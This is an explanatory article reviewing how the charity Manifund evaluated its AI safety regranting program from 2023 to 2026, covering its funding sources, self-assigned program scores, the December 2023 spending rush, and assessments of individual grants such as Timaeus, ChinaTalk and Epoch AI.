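# Manifund's reviews of its own AI safety grantmaking, 2023 to 2026

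## How Manifund's regranting works, and its first reports in 2023

Manifund is a small American charity that passes donors' money on to projects, most of them in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Its main method is regranting, in which a donor's money is divided into separate budgets for chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to fund. Each grant from these budgets is called a regrant. Manifund publishes the grants with the regrantors' reasons. Since July 2023, its staff have also published their own judgments of how well regranting works, first in short newsletters and later in longer reviews.

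### From play money to grants

In 2022, Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, set up the tax-exempt nonprofit now called Manifund so that users could turn their play money into real donations. According to Manifund's review of 2023, the nonprofit started with $500,000 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that drew mainly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In early 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to test a new way of paying for forecasting projects. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, brought in Rachel Weinberg to build the website for it, which became Manifund. The two had a first version running in two weeks.

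Chen and Weinberg met at a conference in August 2022 and married in June 2023. In an application form from that year, Manifund (2023) said that Weinberg wrote more of the code and Chen did the marketing, fundraising and communications. They were the entire staff, and Chen still worked part of each week for Manifold. He left Manifold in 2024. By then, Manifund (2024) reported, the two organizations had separate finances and shared no employees.

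Besides regranting, Manifund ran two programs in 2023, an open call and Alexander's experiment with impact certificates. In the open call, anyone can post a proposal on a public listing, and regrantors or members of the public can fund it, much as on Kickstarter. Impact certificates are shares in a charitable project. Investors buy them early, and they pay out if a funder later rewards the result. In an example on Manifund's site, an investor offers $3,000 for certificates in a pandemic-forecasting project valued at $6,000, which would buy half the project and half of any later reward.

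### How a regrant happens

A donor gives money to the nonprofit and divides it among regrantors, who choose what to fund. The regrantors can be people Manifund already lists or new ones the donor chooses. In its July 2023 launch post, Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between regrantor and recipient, though a regrantor can also pick a proposal from the open call. The regrantor writes an explanation of the grant, which appears on the public site with both parties' names and the amount. Staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. According to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, the recipient also signs an agreement to use the money only for charitable purposes. The money then goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient can withdraw it.

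In 2023, staff expected this process to take less than two weeks. Manifund (2025) later reported that the fastest grants reached the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. The process can be this fast partly because staff check only that a grant is legal and fits Manifund's mission, and leave the regrantor to judge the project's merits.

For example, in the first year, the regrantor Joel Becker came across a team that wanted to submit a biosecurity proposal to the UK government by an October deadline. Becker had a conflict of interest, so he passed the lead to Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor who specialized in biosecurity. She funded the full $41,700 from her own $50,000 budget. A regrantor is not much use without a supply of fundable projects from work and contacts, which people in the field call "dealflow".

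The 2023 regrantors were volunteers. Those who chose grants well could hope for a bigger budget, which donors were free to give them. The quality of past grants therefore matters a good deal to the design, which assumes that someone can judge it.

### The case for delegating

Manifund adopted the model partly in response to the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which disrupted grantmaking across effective altruism. Much AI safety work depended on this movement, which aims to find the most effective ways of doing good. Applicants, including Chen and Weinberg, waited a long time for answers. The two thought one person with a budget could decide faster than a committee.

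They also argued that regrantors know people and projects that a central office would never hear of, and can approach them without waiting for an application. Regranting appealed to donors because it was convenient, since somebody who cares about AI safety but has no time to study it can pick a person to trust. Manifund's fourth reason was that regranting can absorb very large sums, though it conceded that this mattered less to an organization short of money. By 2025 staff had also argued that regrantors can make speculative grants because they don't need a committee's approval. This approach resembles hits-based giving, which accepts many failures in the hope that a few successes will outweigh them.

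Speed is the easiest of these claims to check. It is harder to tell whether a regrantor found a project that other funders would have missed. That depends on the grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money, and nobody can observe the latter.

The regranting model came from the Future Fund, which had tried it in 2022 on a far larger scale. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported that the fund had set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The fund's staff called regranting the model they were "most excited about". They thought they would not otherwise have known of most of the grant opportunities, and the program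 took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call for applications.

This support is weaker than it sounds, because the program was about four months old and more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. The staff wrote that it was too early to tell whether the new projects were any good. Beckstead and colleagues also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by dollar value, without deferring much to the regrantor. That is reassuring evidence against waste, but it also means that trust in the regrantor's private judgment, which is supposed to be the point of regranting, was decisive for perhaps a fifth of the money. They planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX failed within weeks of the trial's end.

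Chen had a personal reason to like the model, because Manifold's first investment round had begun with an offer from a Future Fund regrantor. Manifund changed the model by making every regrant public, letting anyone add to a regrantor's budget, and dropping the fees that the Future Fund had paid its regrantors. In a reply to a comment on the launch post, Chen said he suspected that the old pay scheme created bad incentives. He was less sure about making regrants public than the launch post suggests, and put the chance that Manifund would change course within a year at about 30 percent.

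### Donor D and the two cohorts

The money came from an anonymous donor whom staff call "D". After an introduction in May 2023, D offered $1.5 million over the year, on condition that D could pick the regrantors. D chose five people, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. They included Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Future Fund's team.

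Chen and Weinberg thought five regrantors were too few for any real discussion among them. They added a second cohort of eleven people with about $50,000 each, paid for from Manifund's own funds, mostly a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety projects. Manifund's staff chose this cohort. Where D had looked for strong credentials, they took chances on people with little or no record of making grants, an approach Manifund called "hits-based delegating".

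In both cohorts, the regrantors' budgets added up to more than the money available. Five budgets of $400,000 came to $2 million, against a pool of $1.4 million, and eleven budgets of $50,000 came to $550,000, against a pool of $400,000. Staff did this deliberately with the smaller budgets because they expected some regrantors to do nothing or drop out. One of them, an anonymous persona called Qualy the Lightbulb, soon did.

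Two of the $50,000 budgets went to Chen and Weinberg themselves, which drew the sharpest criticism of the launch. On the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, an anonymous commenter objected that a founder's partner, young and with no history of grantmaking, had $50,000 to give away. Chen answered that the two of them could not build a good tool for regrantors without making real grants on it. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that she would not get a grantmaking job elsewhere, but said the money would otherwise be sitting in a bank account. Other commenters asked why $10,000 would not have taught them as much, which seems a fair question, though Chen replied that $10,000 amounts to a single grant. The arrangement also means that when staff review Manifund's regrants, they review some of their own.

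Another objection was that if regrantors find projects through people they know, the choice of regrantors largely determines who can be found. A commenter pointed out that the first cohort seemed to have nobody from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that it had basically no effect on what they funded. That answers the complaint about the cohort's makeup, but it casts doubt on the idea that location brings local knowledge. Chen and Weinberg conceded that the cohort leaned heavily toward the San Francisco Bay Area and asked for names of people from elsewhere.

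### The first month

The first report, Austin Chen's *What we're funding (week 1)* (2023), came out a week after the launch. Chen was very happy with the publicity. A proposal to recreate a genetically modified bacterium that prevents tooth decay had reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, and Manifund had gained seven new small donors. Fifteen people had applied to become regrantors, and Manifund had taken on two and shortlisted four more.

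Chen was less happy with the number of grants. Regrantors had committed only about $70,000 across six grants. Spending $2 million in six months would take about $77,000 a week, and regrantors had held their budgets since some weeks before the public launch, so they were behind that pace. Chen guessed that regrantors were busy, that write-ups took time, and that regrantors were playing "funder chicken", in which funders who all like a project each wait for another to pay for it. Manifund's remedy was an evening "grantathon" for finishing write-ups. It was also already hoping to raise money for more regrantors, although the existing ones had committed little of their budgets.

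The newsletter praised several projects that were looking for money, and some readers disliked this. Zach Stein-Perlman objected to a glowing description of Holly Elmore, who wanted to organize people in favor of a moratorium on frontier AI, and said that one-sided praise was out of place in a request for funds. Elmore agreed that the question was a fair one to raise, and said her earlier research had not been unusually impactful. Chen tried to turn the dispute into a prediction by asking whether, if Elmore got the money, Manifund would be happy a year later to have funded her. Stein-Perlman replied that she would probably fail, as most advocacy does, and that Chen would probably still think it had been a reasonable grant. His reply identified a problem with Chen's test, since a funder can be content with a grant whether or not the project worked.

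Within three weeks the volume problem had eased. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced more than $600,000 in new commitments to 12 projects, and staff were now very happy with both quantity and quality. Three regrantors had pooled their budgets to give about half of that sum, $310,000, to Apollo Research, a new organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. This time Manifund's complaint was about its own operations. Applicants were waiting too long for replies, and a payment company had closed the charity's account, which made transfers abroad slower and more expensive. This was awkward for a program whose selling point was speed, but to its credit Manifund reported it near the top. Funder chicken also persisted.

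In the same report, Manifund raised the budgets of two regrantors, Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, by $50,000 each in recognition of excellent regrants. The program had been public for about a month and hardly any of the funded work could have produced results, so the increases rewarded energy and choices that looked right at the time.

By September, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023), the charity had raised about $2.4 million since it began and committed about $0.8 million of it. Manifund asked Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, for $5 million, partly to give larger budgets to "high-performing regrantors". Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025, turned down the application.

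### Judging people who know more

Picking out a high-performing regrantor is harder than it sounds, for a reason that Manifund stated openly at the end of its first year. Staff hand decisions to regrantors because regrantors know their fields better than staff or donors do. It follows, staff wrote, that "it's really hard for us to make judgements about their decisions". When staff approve of a regrant, the approval may be little more than the trust that earned the regrantor a budget in the first place. When they disapprove, the regrantor may simply know something they don't. Every later review runs into this. The main ones are:

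- Manifund's *2023 in Review*, by Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg, around the turn of 2024
- Manifund's retrospective on the first quarter of 2024, by its staff, spring 2024
- *What makes a good "regrant"?*, by Jesse Richardson of Manifund, with notes by Chen, 2025
- Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, by Chen and a colleague, 2026
- Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, by its staff, 2026

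## The review of 2023: scores, totals and budgets left until December

In *2023 in Review*, Chen and Weinberg graded their own programs for the first time. Its figures date from mid-January 2024, judging by a screenshot in Manifund's copy of the text. By then Manifund had sent $2.06 million to 88 projects. Of these, 54 received grants and 34 raised a total of $45,000 through impact certificates. Outside donors supplied $95,000 of the grant money. Regrantors directed the rest, about $1.9 million, so any review of Manifund in 2023 is mostly about regranting.

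About three quarters of the money, $1.57 million, went to 27 projects in technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems themselves safe. That is about $58,000 per project. Ten projects in AI governance, which deals with laws and institutions, received $112,000, or about $11,000 each. Science and technology received $118,000, biosecurity $97,000, and forecasting $76,000 across 35 projects. These categories overlap because a project could count under more than one. Technical work probably received the most money because of who held the largest budgets.

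Manifund later published a higher figure for 2023. Chen reported on its tax filing in *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, a Manifund newsletter from late 2024, writing that the charity had raised about $3 million in 2023 and disbursed about $2.6 million. According to data on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, the $2.6 million is total spending, made up of $2.49 million in grants, $83,000 in pay and $53,000 in other costs. The grants alone are still some $430,000 above the review's total, and the difference remains unexplained.

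### The scores

Chen and Weinberg scored each program out of ten. They gave regranting as a whole a 7.

| Program | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Small regrantors | 8 | Several worked much harder than expected, and strong candidates applied to join |
| Large regrantors | 7 | Good grants, but few of them and little discussion with other regrantors |
| Impact certificates | 7 | The mechanism worked, but funders and investors were hard to find |
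| Dashboard for EA Funds, another grantmaker | 7 | Weinberg built it in under two weeks, and it might lead to more joint work |
| Open call | 6 | It brought in new projects and donors, but screening took constant effort |
| Charity donations by Manifold users | 4 | Users liked it, but staff were only keeping it running |
| Certificates for an essay contest | 2 | Most entrants declined, including all the eventual winners |

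Staff did not define the scale, and it clearly does not measure money moved or good done. Impact certificates got the same 7 as regranting, which moved about forty times as much money. Chen called certificates Manifund's most exciting project even though they had not found a real market, so their score seems to reflect a good deal of hope. Within months, Manifund was "less excited" by them. The essay contest got a low score. Open Philanthropy was offering $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund invited the entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Manifund approached the organizer too late for an official partnership, and only five essays were included.

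The open call's score of 6 is more informative. The call attracted 150 proposals, and about forty individuals, most of them strangers to the staff, gave the $95,000. Chen spent half of his own regranting budget on projects he found there. But many proposals looked weak or unsuitable, and regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. The open call's biggest success also got most of its money from one regrantor. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, raised $190,000 from eight sources, and $150,000 of that came from Tristan Hume of Anthropic.

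### Eminent regrantors and little-known ones

Staff were reasonably happy with the grants that D's five regrantors made but wished the five had taken part more consistently. Manifund explained that such eminent people are busy and that $400,000 is not enough to make them spend much time looking for grants. The scheme rewards good grantmaking with a larger budget, which may not mean much to the people whose judgment donors most want.

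Evan Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants, all in technical AI safety. Together, the five holders of larger budgets initiated 5 grants and supported 15. The eleven holders of small budgets had less than a third of the money but initiated 11 grants and supported 41.

The difference per person is smaller than it appears from the review's description. Both groups initiated an average of one grant per member, and the large regrantors supported an average of 3 each, compared with 3.7 for the small ones. The difference is larger without Hubinger. If his nine grants are among the large regrantors' fifteen, the other four people made about six between them. Some of the small regrantors did nothing or withdrew, so the active ones did more than the group's average.

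A count of grants is a poor measure of a regrantor because it doesn't show how quickly they acted or whether they checked on the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's $400,000 for computing costs on research supervised by Ethan Perez counts as one grant. Aschenbrenner paid half only a couple of days after Perez asked for help, and the other half two months later, after seeing progress.

Staff admired the small regrantors' initiative. Joel Becker and Renan Araujo, for example, set up a scholarship for people who came from China or had lived there and wanted to research AI safety. They invited nine people recommended by a trusted source and offered each between $2,400 and $4,800. Both regrantors had joined through an application process that Manifund opened after the launch. Chen and Weinberg wrote that they had started regranting partly because of the prospect of grantmaking like this.

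They were not neutral judges of the two groups, however. They had picked the small regrantors and were themselves among them, so the 8 was partly a grade for their own choices. It may still be right, and they did report one result that reflected badly on them. They had expected good regrants to attract donations to the regrantors' budgets, but very little came because individual donors preferred to give to particular projects. The mechanism that was supposed to reward good regrantors with more money therefore depended almost entirely on D and Manifund's staff.

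Chen had wanted to take more chances on unknown people from the beginning. In July 2023, in *Manifund Regranting Program*, Chen asked the funder Lightspeed to fund budgets for 5 to 20 "offbeat individuals", some perhaps with no connection to effective altruism. Lightspeed said no. Manifund was still applying the lesson about busy people in 2025, when it was looking for regrantors with time to spare, ideally at least five hours a month for talking to recipients and writing up grants. It remained open to eminent people, though, and in a note to Richardson's review that year, Chen pointed out that famous regrantors make fundraising easier.

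### The rush in December

Manifund had anticipated that spending might be slow. When it announced the program in July 2023, it said the first round would end once the pool was spent or after six months. A commenter warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money, and Chen replied that this was already one of his top concerns. About 60 percent of the review's $2.06 million went out after early September, going by the commitments Manifund had reported to Open Philanthropy.

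About two weeks before the end of the year, much of D's money still looked likely to go unspent. Then Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, another of D's five, sent in last-minute recommendations and used up their budgets. Staff were glad the money had reached projects but thought the timing was wasteful. The best opportunities were unlikely to have all turned up in late December, so the regrantors had either passed over somewhat better projects earlier in the year or could have funded the same projects months sooner.

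The regrantors' behavior makes sense given the rules. A regrantor with a fixed budget has a reason to hold money back in case a better grant comes along. That reason disappears as the deadline approaches, because any decent grant is better than losing the budget. Staff drew much the same conclusion and wrote that future budgets should not give people an incentive to wait until the final week.

The budgets also added up to more than the money behind them. This did no harm while most of D's regrantors were slow to spend, but in the rush several spent at once and recommended more than Manifund could pay, so staff turned down two grants they would have approved at any other time. Chen and Weinberg apologized to the two applicants, who may have believed the money was coming.

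At least one late grant seems to have turned out well. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists among its top successes a $190,000 grant from Hendrycks to the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. The grant funded a set of 3,600 questions that test AI models for hazardous knowledge. It is dated January 2024, so it was probably one of the last-minute recommendations. Its success does not answer the staff's complaint, which was about the months lost.

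### How staff judged quality

Chen and Weinberg called the quality of the projects one of the most important measures of success and one of the hardest to evaluate. Their verdict was that it "generally seemed pretty high". They based this on three tests, and said that almost every grant passed at least one of them:

- Someone with special knowledge of the team or the work had evaluated the grant, and staff felt comfortable deferring to that person.
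- The grant had a counterfactual effect, or the money came sooner than it otherwise would have when speed mattered.
- The grant was obviously good, of the sort that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an established funder in effective altruism, would make.

These tests are very easy to pass. Passing the first depends on the regrantor's standing and is little evidence about the grant. Among the highlighted grants, Hubinger gave $100,000 to a team whose leader he had mentored, and Gleave gave $10,500 to a former student he still worked with. Both knew far more about the recipients than Manifund could, but they were also judging people they already liked. Nobody can tell from the test whether a grant was made because of that knowledge or because the regrantor liked the recipient.

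The third test works against the second, because if the LTFF would gladly have made a grant, perhaps it would have done so, and Manifund's money changed less. A grant had to pass only one test, so it could fail only if its regrantor had no special knowledge, the money made no difference, and an established funder would have hesitated. None of the tests involves looking at what a project produced. That is forgivable in January 2024, when many of the grants were a few months old or less, but it means the verdict mostly reflects confidence in the regrantors. Staff partly conceded this and asked readers whether the assessment seemed accurate. The only comment on the EA Forum post is an automatically generated summary.

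D's opinion is the closest thing to an outside check. At a midpoint review in September, D judged the regrants somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing the program. With $1.5 million at stake, D had strong reason to be honest. But D had also picked the regrantors, nobody has published what D expected, and the review took place before Manifund had distributed most of the year's money.

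Becker, one of the regrantors, commented on the EA Forum as joel bkr and called it a bad sign that over 30 percent of Manifund's funding had gone to just three recipients: MATS, Apollo Research and the LTFF. He did not think any of them especially needed regranting. Giving to the LTFF is particularly odd, because the regrantor hands the decision back to a conventional grantmaker. Another commenter blamed a matching scheme, under which Open Philanthropy added to donations that the LTFF received, and Becker accepted that explanation. The scheme explains the LTFF's share but not the grants to MATS and Apollo Research.

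### Becker's half year

Becker had a budget of about $50,000 and made eight grants in the second half of 2023, from $1,500 to $17,550. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage. Before becoming a regrantor he had run a selective fellowship, and he thought he was good at picking people. He later decided he had been "pretty wrong" about this. Only one of the eight grants, $10,000 to Greg Sadler's organization, came from asking his network for recommendations. Only one other, $7,200 to Robert Long for research on whether AI systems could be conscious, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway.

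He had three guesses as to why. Good leads may come from talking to people in person, and 2023 had been an isolated year for him. People don't tell a funder with only a fraction of $50,000 to offer that someone should start a new organization. The people he asked also didn't usually look for new opportunities. Sadler's recommender, for instance, had already made a regrant to Sadler.

The regrantor's network is one of Manifund's main arguments for the regranting model. If a regrantor as well-connected and energetic as Becker found a quarter of his grants this way, other regrantors' networks may be worth less than Manifund assumes. But this is one person's experience over about five months, and Becker still thought the network might be an advantage in future.

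He was happier with how he had worked. He tried to move quickly, criticize proposals in public and look for projects that other funders would miss. He left some projects for better-qualified grantmakers to assess, and all of those found money elsewhere. He also believed that three of his recipients, including Long, would not have asked anyone for funding without him. That is better evidence of a counterfactual effect than anything in the staff's tests, although it rests on Becker's word. His growing confidence in his own judgment has a weaker basis, because it came largely from seeing other regrantors defer to his reasoning and other funders follow his grants, rather than from the grants' results.

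Becker and Chen disagreed about how much more money regrantors could use. Chen thought most of the small regrantors could handle $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Becker felt comfortable giving away about $1 million part-time, but was skeptical that the others had that many productive grants to make. Even in his own case, he saw sharply diminishing returns after the first $10,000. The grant to Long was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. He wrote that funding him after that meant relying on his taste rather than his private information. If other regrantors are like him, it would be better to give small budgets to many people than to keep raising the budgets of a few.

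Joel Becker estimated that a similar grantmaking process would take about 59 hours, excluding the extra time he had spent for fun and practice. That is nearly 12 hours a month, more than twice what Manifund later asked of its regrantors, but Becker didn't mind. Making choices where professional peers could see his mistakes forced him to think harder than he ever had about his own donations, and he planned to stop his recurring gifts to charity as a result.

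### The weaknesses staff admitted

Fundraising came first on the staff's list. Lightspeed, Open Philanthropy and the startup investor Y Combinator had all turned Manifund down. Chen and Weinberg had often talked about finding donors outside effective altruism, such as technology founders and financial traders, but admitted they had never seriously tried. Money for regrantors was the main limit on the program, which already had more good applicants than budgets.

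Manifund had a staff of 1.5 because Chen worked only about half time. Two of the three board members had joined when the charity only passed on donations from Manifold's users, and Chen wanted to add people who knew its newer fields. Discussion among regrantors was lively for the first couple of months, then tapered off.

Staff were pleased with how quickly recipients got their money, but thought they had done only slightly better than other funders at giving feedback. After a grant was paid, regrantors and recipients had little contact, and Manifund offered no support. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who sent monthly updates to the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, was an exception. Chen and Weinberg saw the lack of contact and support as a failure to help recipients, and considered nudging regrantors to check in every month. The lack of contact also made projects harder to review, since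 staff who rarely hear from a project have little to judge it by except the reasons for funding it.

Finally, Chen and Weinberg wondered whether they were trying too many things. Besides the programs they had scored, Manifund had lent $300,000 each to the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and a trading firm belonging to Abramovitch, and both loans earned a return. It had also invested $40,000 in the company behind the tooth-decay bacterium. Chen and Weinberg then listed new ambitions, including impact certificates at ten times the scale, a website for hosting other people's contests, and a central hub for tracking all charitable giving. In a funding application written early in 2024, Manifund asked for $500,000 to support a staff of four or five and set a goal of moving between $10 million and $100 million that year.

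## 2024 and 2025: from scoring programs to judging single grants

In the review of 2023, staff had scored impact certificates as highly as regranting. Their enthusiasm faded over the next few months, as three programs that used certificates ended. Manifund reported in its retrospective on the first quarter of 2024 that all three had trouble finding investors.

### Three more attempts at impact certificates

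The largest was part of ACX Grants, through which Scott Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants he turned down could sell certificates instead, and investors put about $50,000 into 12 of their projects. Five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, agreed to reward successful projects in 2025. But Alexander had already funded most of the obviously good proposals. The rest were hard to compare because they ranged from a public Turing test to legal work for chickens. The funders' goals were also so broad that investors could not tell how much a successful project might earn.

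The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects connected with Manifold. Its evaluators offered to buy certificates every month, but they priced only the work done so far. Creators expected higher offers after doing more work, so nobody sold until the final round. The best projects had raised nothing from investors at the start, and staff concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. In the third program, an essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk, certificates confused the writers and attracted no investors.

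After this, staff still had not found a case in which certificates "led to better funding decisions". This was a stricter test than the one used for the 2023 scores.

Staff were much happier with an experiment they had improvised along the way, in which they gave 24 volunteers $500 each to get more people investing in the ACX projects. These "micro-regrantors" wrote careful comments and directed about $17,000, including an extra $5,000 that Anton Makiievskyi, the donor behind the budgets, gave to one of them after reading his comments. Staff had hoped in 2023 that good regrants would attract new money in this way, but they brought in hardly any. Staff called the experiment a huge success, although their evidence was mostly that people enjoyed it. The 17 who answered a survey rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average, where 3 was neutral. Most projects also needed more than $500, and the volunteers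 did not coordinate well.

For the next quarter, staff planned a forecasting festival, prize contests and a service to handle donations for other organizations. They also renewed AI safety regranting, with about $1.6 million for six regrantors: Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The first four had been among D's five regrantors, a group staff had scored below the little-known regrantors. Staff did not explain the choice, but donors may have preferred famous names.

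### No annual review for 2024 or 2025

Manifund does not seem to have published a review of 2024 or 2025 like the one for 2023. In its late-2024 newsletter, it put off the write-up of another program, EA Community Choice, to "someday". Manifund published nothing in the newsletter between September 12, 2025 and March 9, 2026, when a review of the year would normally appear. The next post, *One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (2026), reviews a year of work at Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco.

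By late 2024, Chen and Weinberg were busy with a newborn baby and a conference they were organizing. They also knew from the Community Fund how tedious evaluation can be. Fewer people from Manifold had taken part each month, and the last evaluations came a month late.

Chen wanted better estimates of what the grants achieved. In the September 2025 issue of Manifund's newsletter, he introduced regrantor Marcus Abramovitch's attempt to compare AI safety YouTube channels by quality-adjusted minutes watched per dollar spent. Abramovitch started with videos because views are easy to count. Most of what regrantors fund has no comparable count, and the main public judgment of those grants from 2024 and 2025 is Jesse Richardson's review.

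### Six grants

Richardson had just joined Manifund from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and described the review as "low-confidence, hot takes". Richardson looked for early projects that needed money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and grants that drew on a regrantor's expertise. As a newcomer, Richardson had no past choices to defend, which is an advantage over Chen and Weinberg's grading of 2023. But Weinberg had helped fund one of the good examples, and the review was also an appeal to donors.

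| Recipient | From regrantors | Regrantors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Hubinger, Weinberg, Abramovitch, Kidd | Good |
| ChinaTalk | $37,000 | Becker, Hubinger | Good |
| Shallow Review of AI safety | $9,000 | Nanda, Kidd | Good |
| Epoch AI | $200,000 | Aschenbrenner | Poor fit |
| AI Frontiers | $250,000 | Hendrycks | Poor fit |
| SaferAI | $100,000 | Gleave | Poor fit |

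The poor fits received $550,000, almost three times as much as the good examples, and all came from people among D's original five. Richardson chose the examples, so they cannot show how regranting performed overall, but they are consistent with the staff's earlier preference for the little-known regrantors.

**Timaeus** studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founders suspected that important changes happen in sudden jumps, called phase transitions, and that a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory could help explain them. The grant was meant to find out whether this idea was worth pursuing. Richardson liked the novel idea and the detailed six-month plan, and thought the research could matter a lot if the founders were right.

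Hubinger, the main funder, had mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, in the MATS program. Richardson considered this regranting at its best, because donors can tell that Hubinger is an expert but not which of his students are promising. Timaeus later published numerous papers, spoke at the leading AI companies and raised $500,000 from SFF. Hoogland said that the grant let the team start months earlier and that the regrantors' public reasons probably helped persuade later funders. Richardson thought the later money would probably have come anyway, and so claimed only that the grant gave the team a head start of several months and more financial security. Hoogland's account supports that claim, though recipients seldom criticize their funders.

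Richardson was less cautious about the research and, despite admitting to a "shallow understanding" of it, concluded that the agenda had turned out to be worthwhile. In an earlier draft of *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson had also relied on endorsements from two respected researchers. Gleave gave Timaeus $50,000 for its next stage but was more guarded, even though he advised the team informally and so had more reason than most to be generous. He was impressed by how well the team worked, but he had not had time to evaluate the research in depth and was somewhat skeptical because he had seen similar theories explain little in the past.

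**ChinaTalk**, the newsletter from the essay contest, had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year before its first grant. Joel Becker argued that philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise, and that advertisers were nervous too. Richardson reported that since the first grant, ChinaTalk had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and its team had grown to six people. It had also covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before DeepSeek shook Western markets in January 2025.

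A grant larger than a recipient's yearly budget very likely made a difference. But the outcomes Richardson listed are those of a successful newsletter, and their value for AI safety rests on the argument that the future of AI will depend on relations between the United States and China. Richardson, a former trader, said the DeepSeek coverage might have been worth a lot of money to someone trading on it, which is a good sign for the journalism but little evidence of a benefit to safety.

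### Who paid for the Shallow Review

The smallest of the six grants paid for an update to a survey of everyone working on AI safety. The forecaster and researcher Gavin Leech had co-written the 2023 edition without pay. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, he asked for $8,000 for a basic update taking 80 hours, or up to $17,000 for a fuller one with a glossy report for policymakers. Nanda paid for the basic version. He thought newcomers would find the list useful, but he was not convinced that much had changed since 2023, and he expected readers to point out errors in the comments.

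The update came out in December 2024 and got about half the upvotes of the first edition. Richardson found this a little disappointing but would still have endorsed the grant. Nanda, who had doubts when he made the grant, was less optimistic that it had been a particularly good one. Leech became a regrantor in 2025. In his Manifund profile, he offered to fund "things like my Shallow Review of the field but better".

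Richardson also praised how a small regrant had drawn in other money. In a 2026 post inviting donors to become regrantors with their own funds, Manifund gave a simple account of what happened. It said that Nanda gave $8,000, Chen mentioned the project in an EA Forum post, and this led Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) "to fund the rest".

That is not quite what happened. By Richardson's account, $9,000 came from Nanda and Kidd, $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors. Open Philanthropy gave less than a fifth of the total, which was well above Leech's highest request. Its money may not have been needed for the 2024 edition. Before Open Philanthropy announced its grant on the project page, Leech had asked donors there to stop sending money because a private donor had offered to cover the difference. Some of the surplus went to the 2025 edition. Nobody made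 the glossy report, which Open Philanthropy had chosen not to fund.

Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Chen's post had brought the project to its attention, but added that Leech could have applied to one of Open Philanthropy's own programs. Chen answered that he had known vaguely about the program but would not have thought of it for Leech. He had assumed that Open Philanthropy mostly wanted projects asking for $100,000 or more and would take three months to answer. Putz said his team made many smaller grants and would probably have decided much faster. The regrant was still useful as a quick start and an advertisement, but a large funder was already willing to pay for this kind of work, and Manifund had misunderstood what that funder would consider.

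### The three poor fits

Chen worried that readers would see the other half of the review as a list of bad projects. In a note to Richardson's review, he wrote that some of the recipients were amazing and deserved much more funding, but he objected that another funder, or a donor giving directly, could have supported them just as well. He compared a good regrant to an early investment in a person nobody else has noticed yet, and these three grants to putting more money into a company that has already raised plenty.

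**Epoch AI**, which studies and forecasts progress in AI, received its $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. On Manifund's page for the grant, Aschenbrenner argued that better benchmarks would help forecast when very capable AI will arrive and so inform policymakers. He acknowledged that the pilot might fail and that Epoch had other funding, though none for this project. The budget was confidential.

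Richardson disliked the secrecy because other funders could learn little from the grant, and thought regrantors do better giving smaller sums to more projects. Epoch also already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists another $1 million in general support from two people in the same month as the regrant. General support can pay for anything, so Epoch could presumably have funded the pilot itself if its leaders had thought it important enough.

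Richardson's last and more serious objection was that a new benchmark may help AI companies make their models more capable, because they increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to most of it. Richardson believed that speeding up AI makes a global catastrophe more likely. This objection applies whoever funds the project, so it does not fit Chen's assurance that the three grants were merely unsuited to regranting.

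**AI Frontiers** is an online magazine about AI safety published by the Center for AI Safety. The Manifund proposal, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, lists Hendrycks, the center's director, as a member of the project's team. Richardson liked the first articles and thought the money reasonably spent, but saw little point in sending it through a regrantor. Regranting is meant for donors who trust Hendrycks to find and judge other people's work, and those who admire his own work can give to his center directly.

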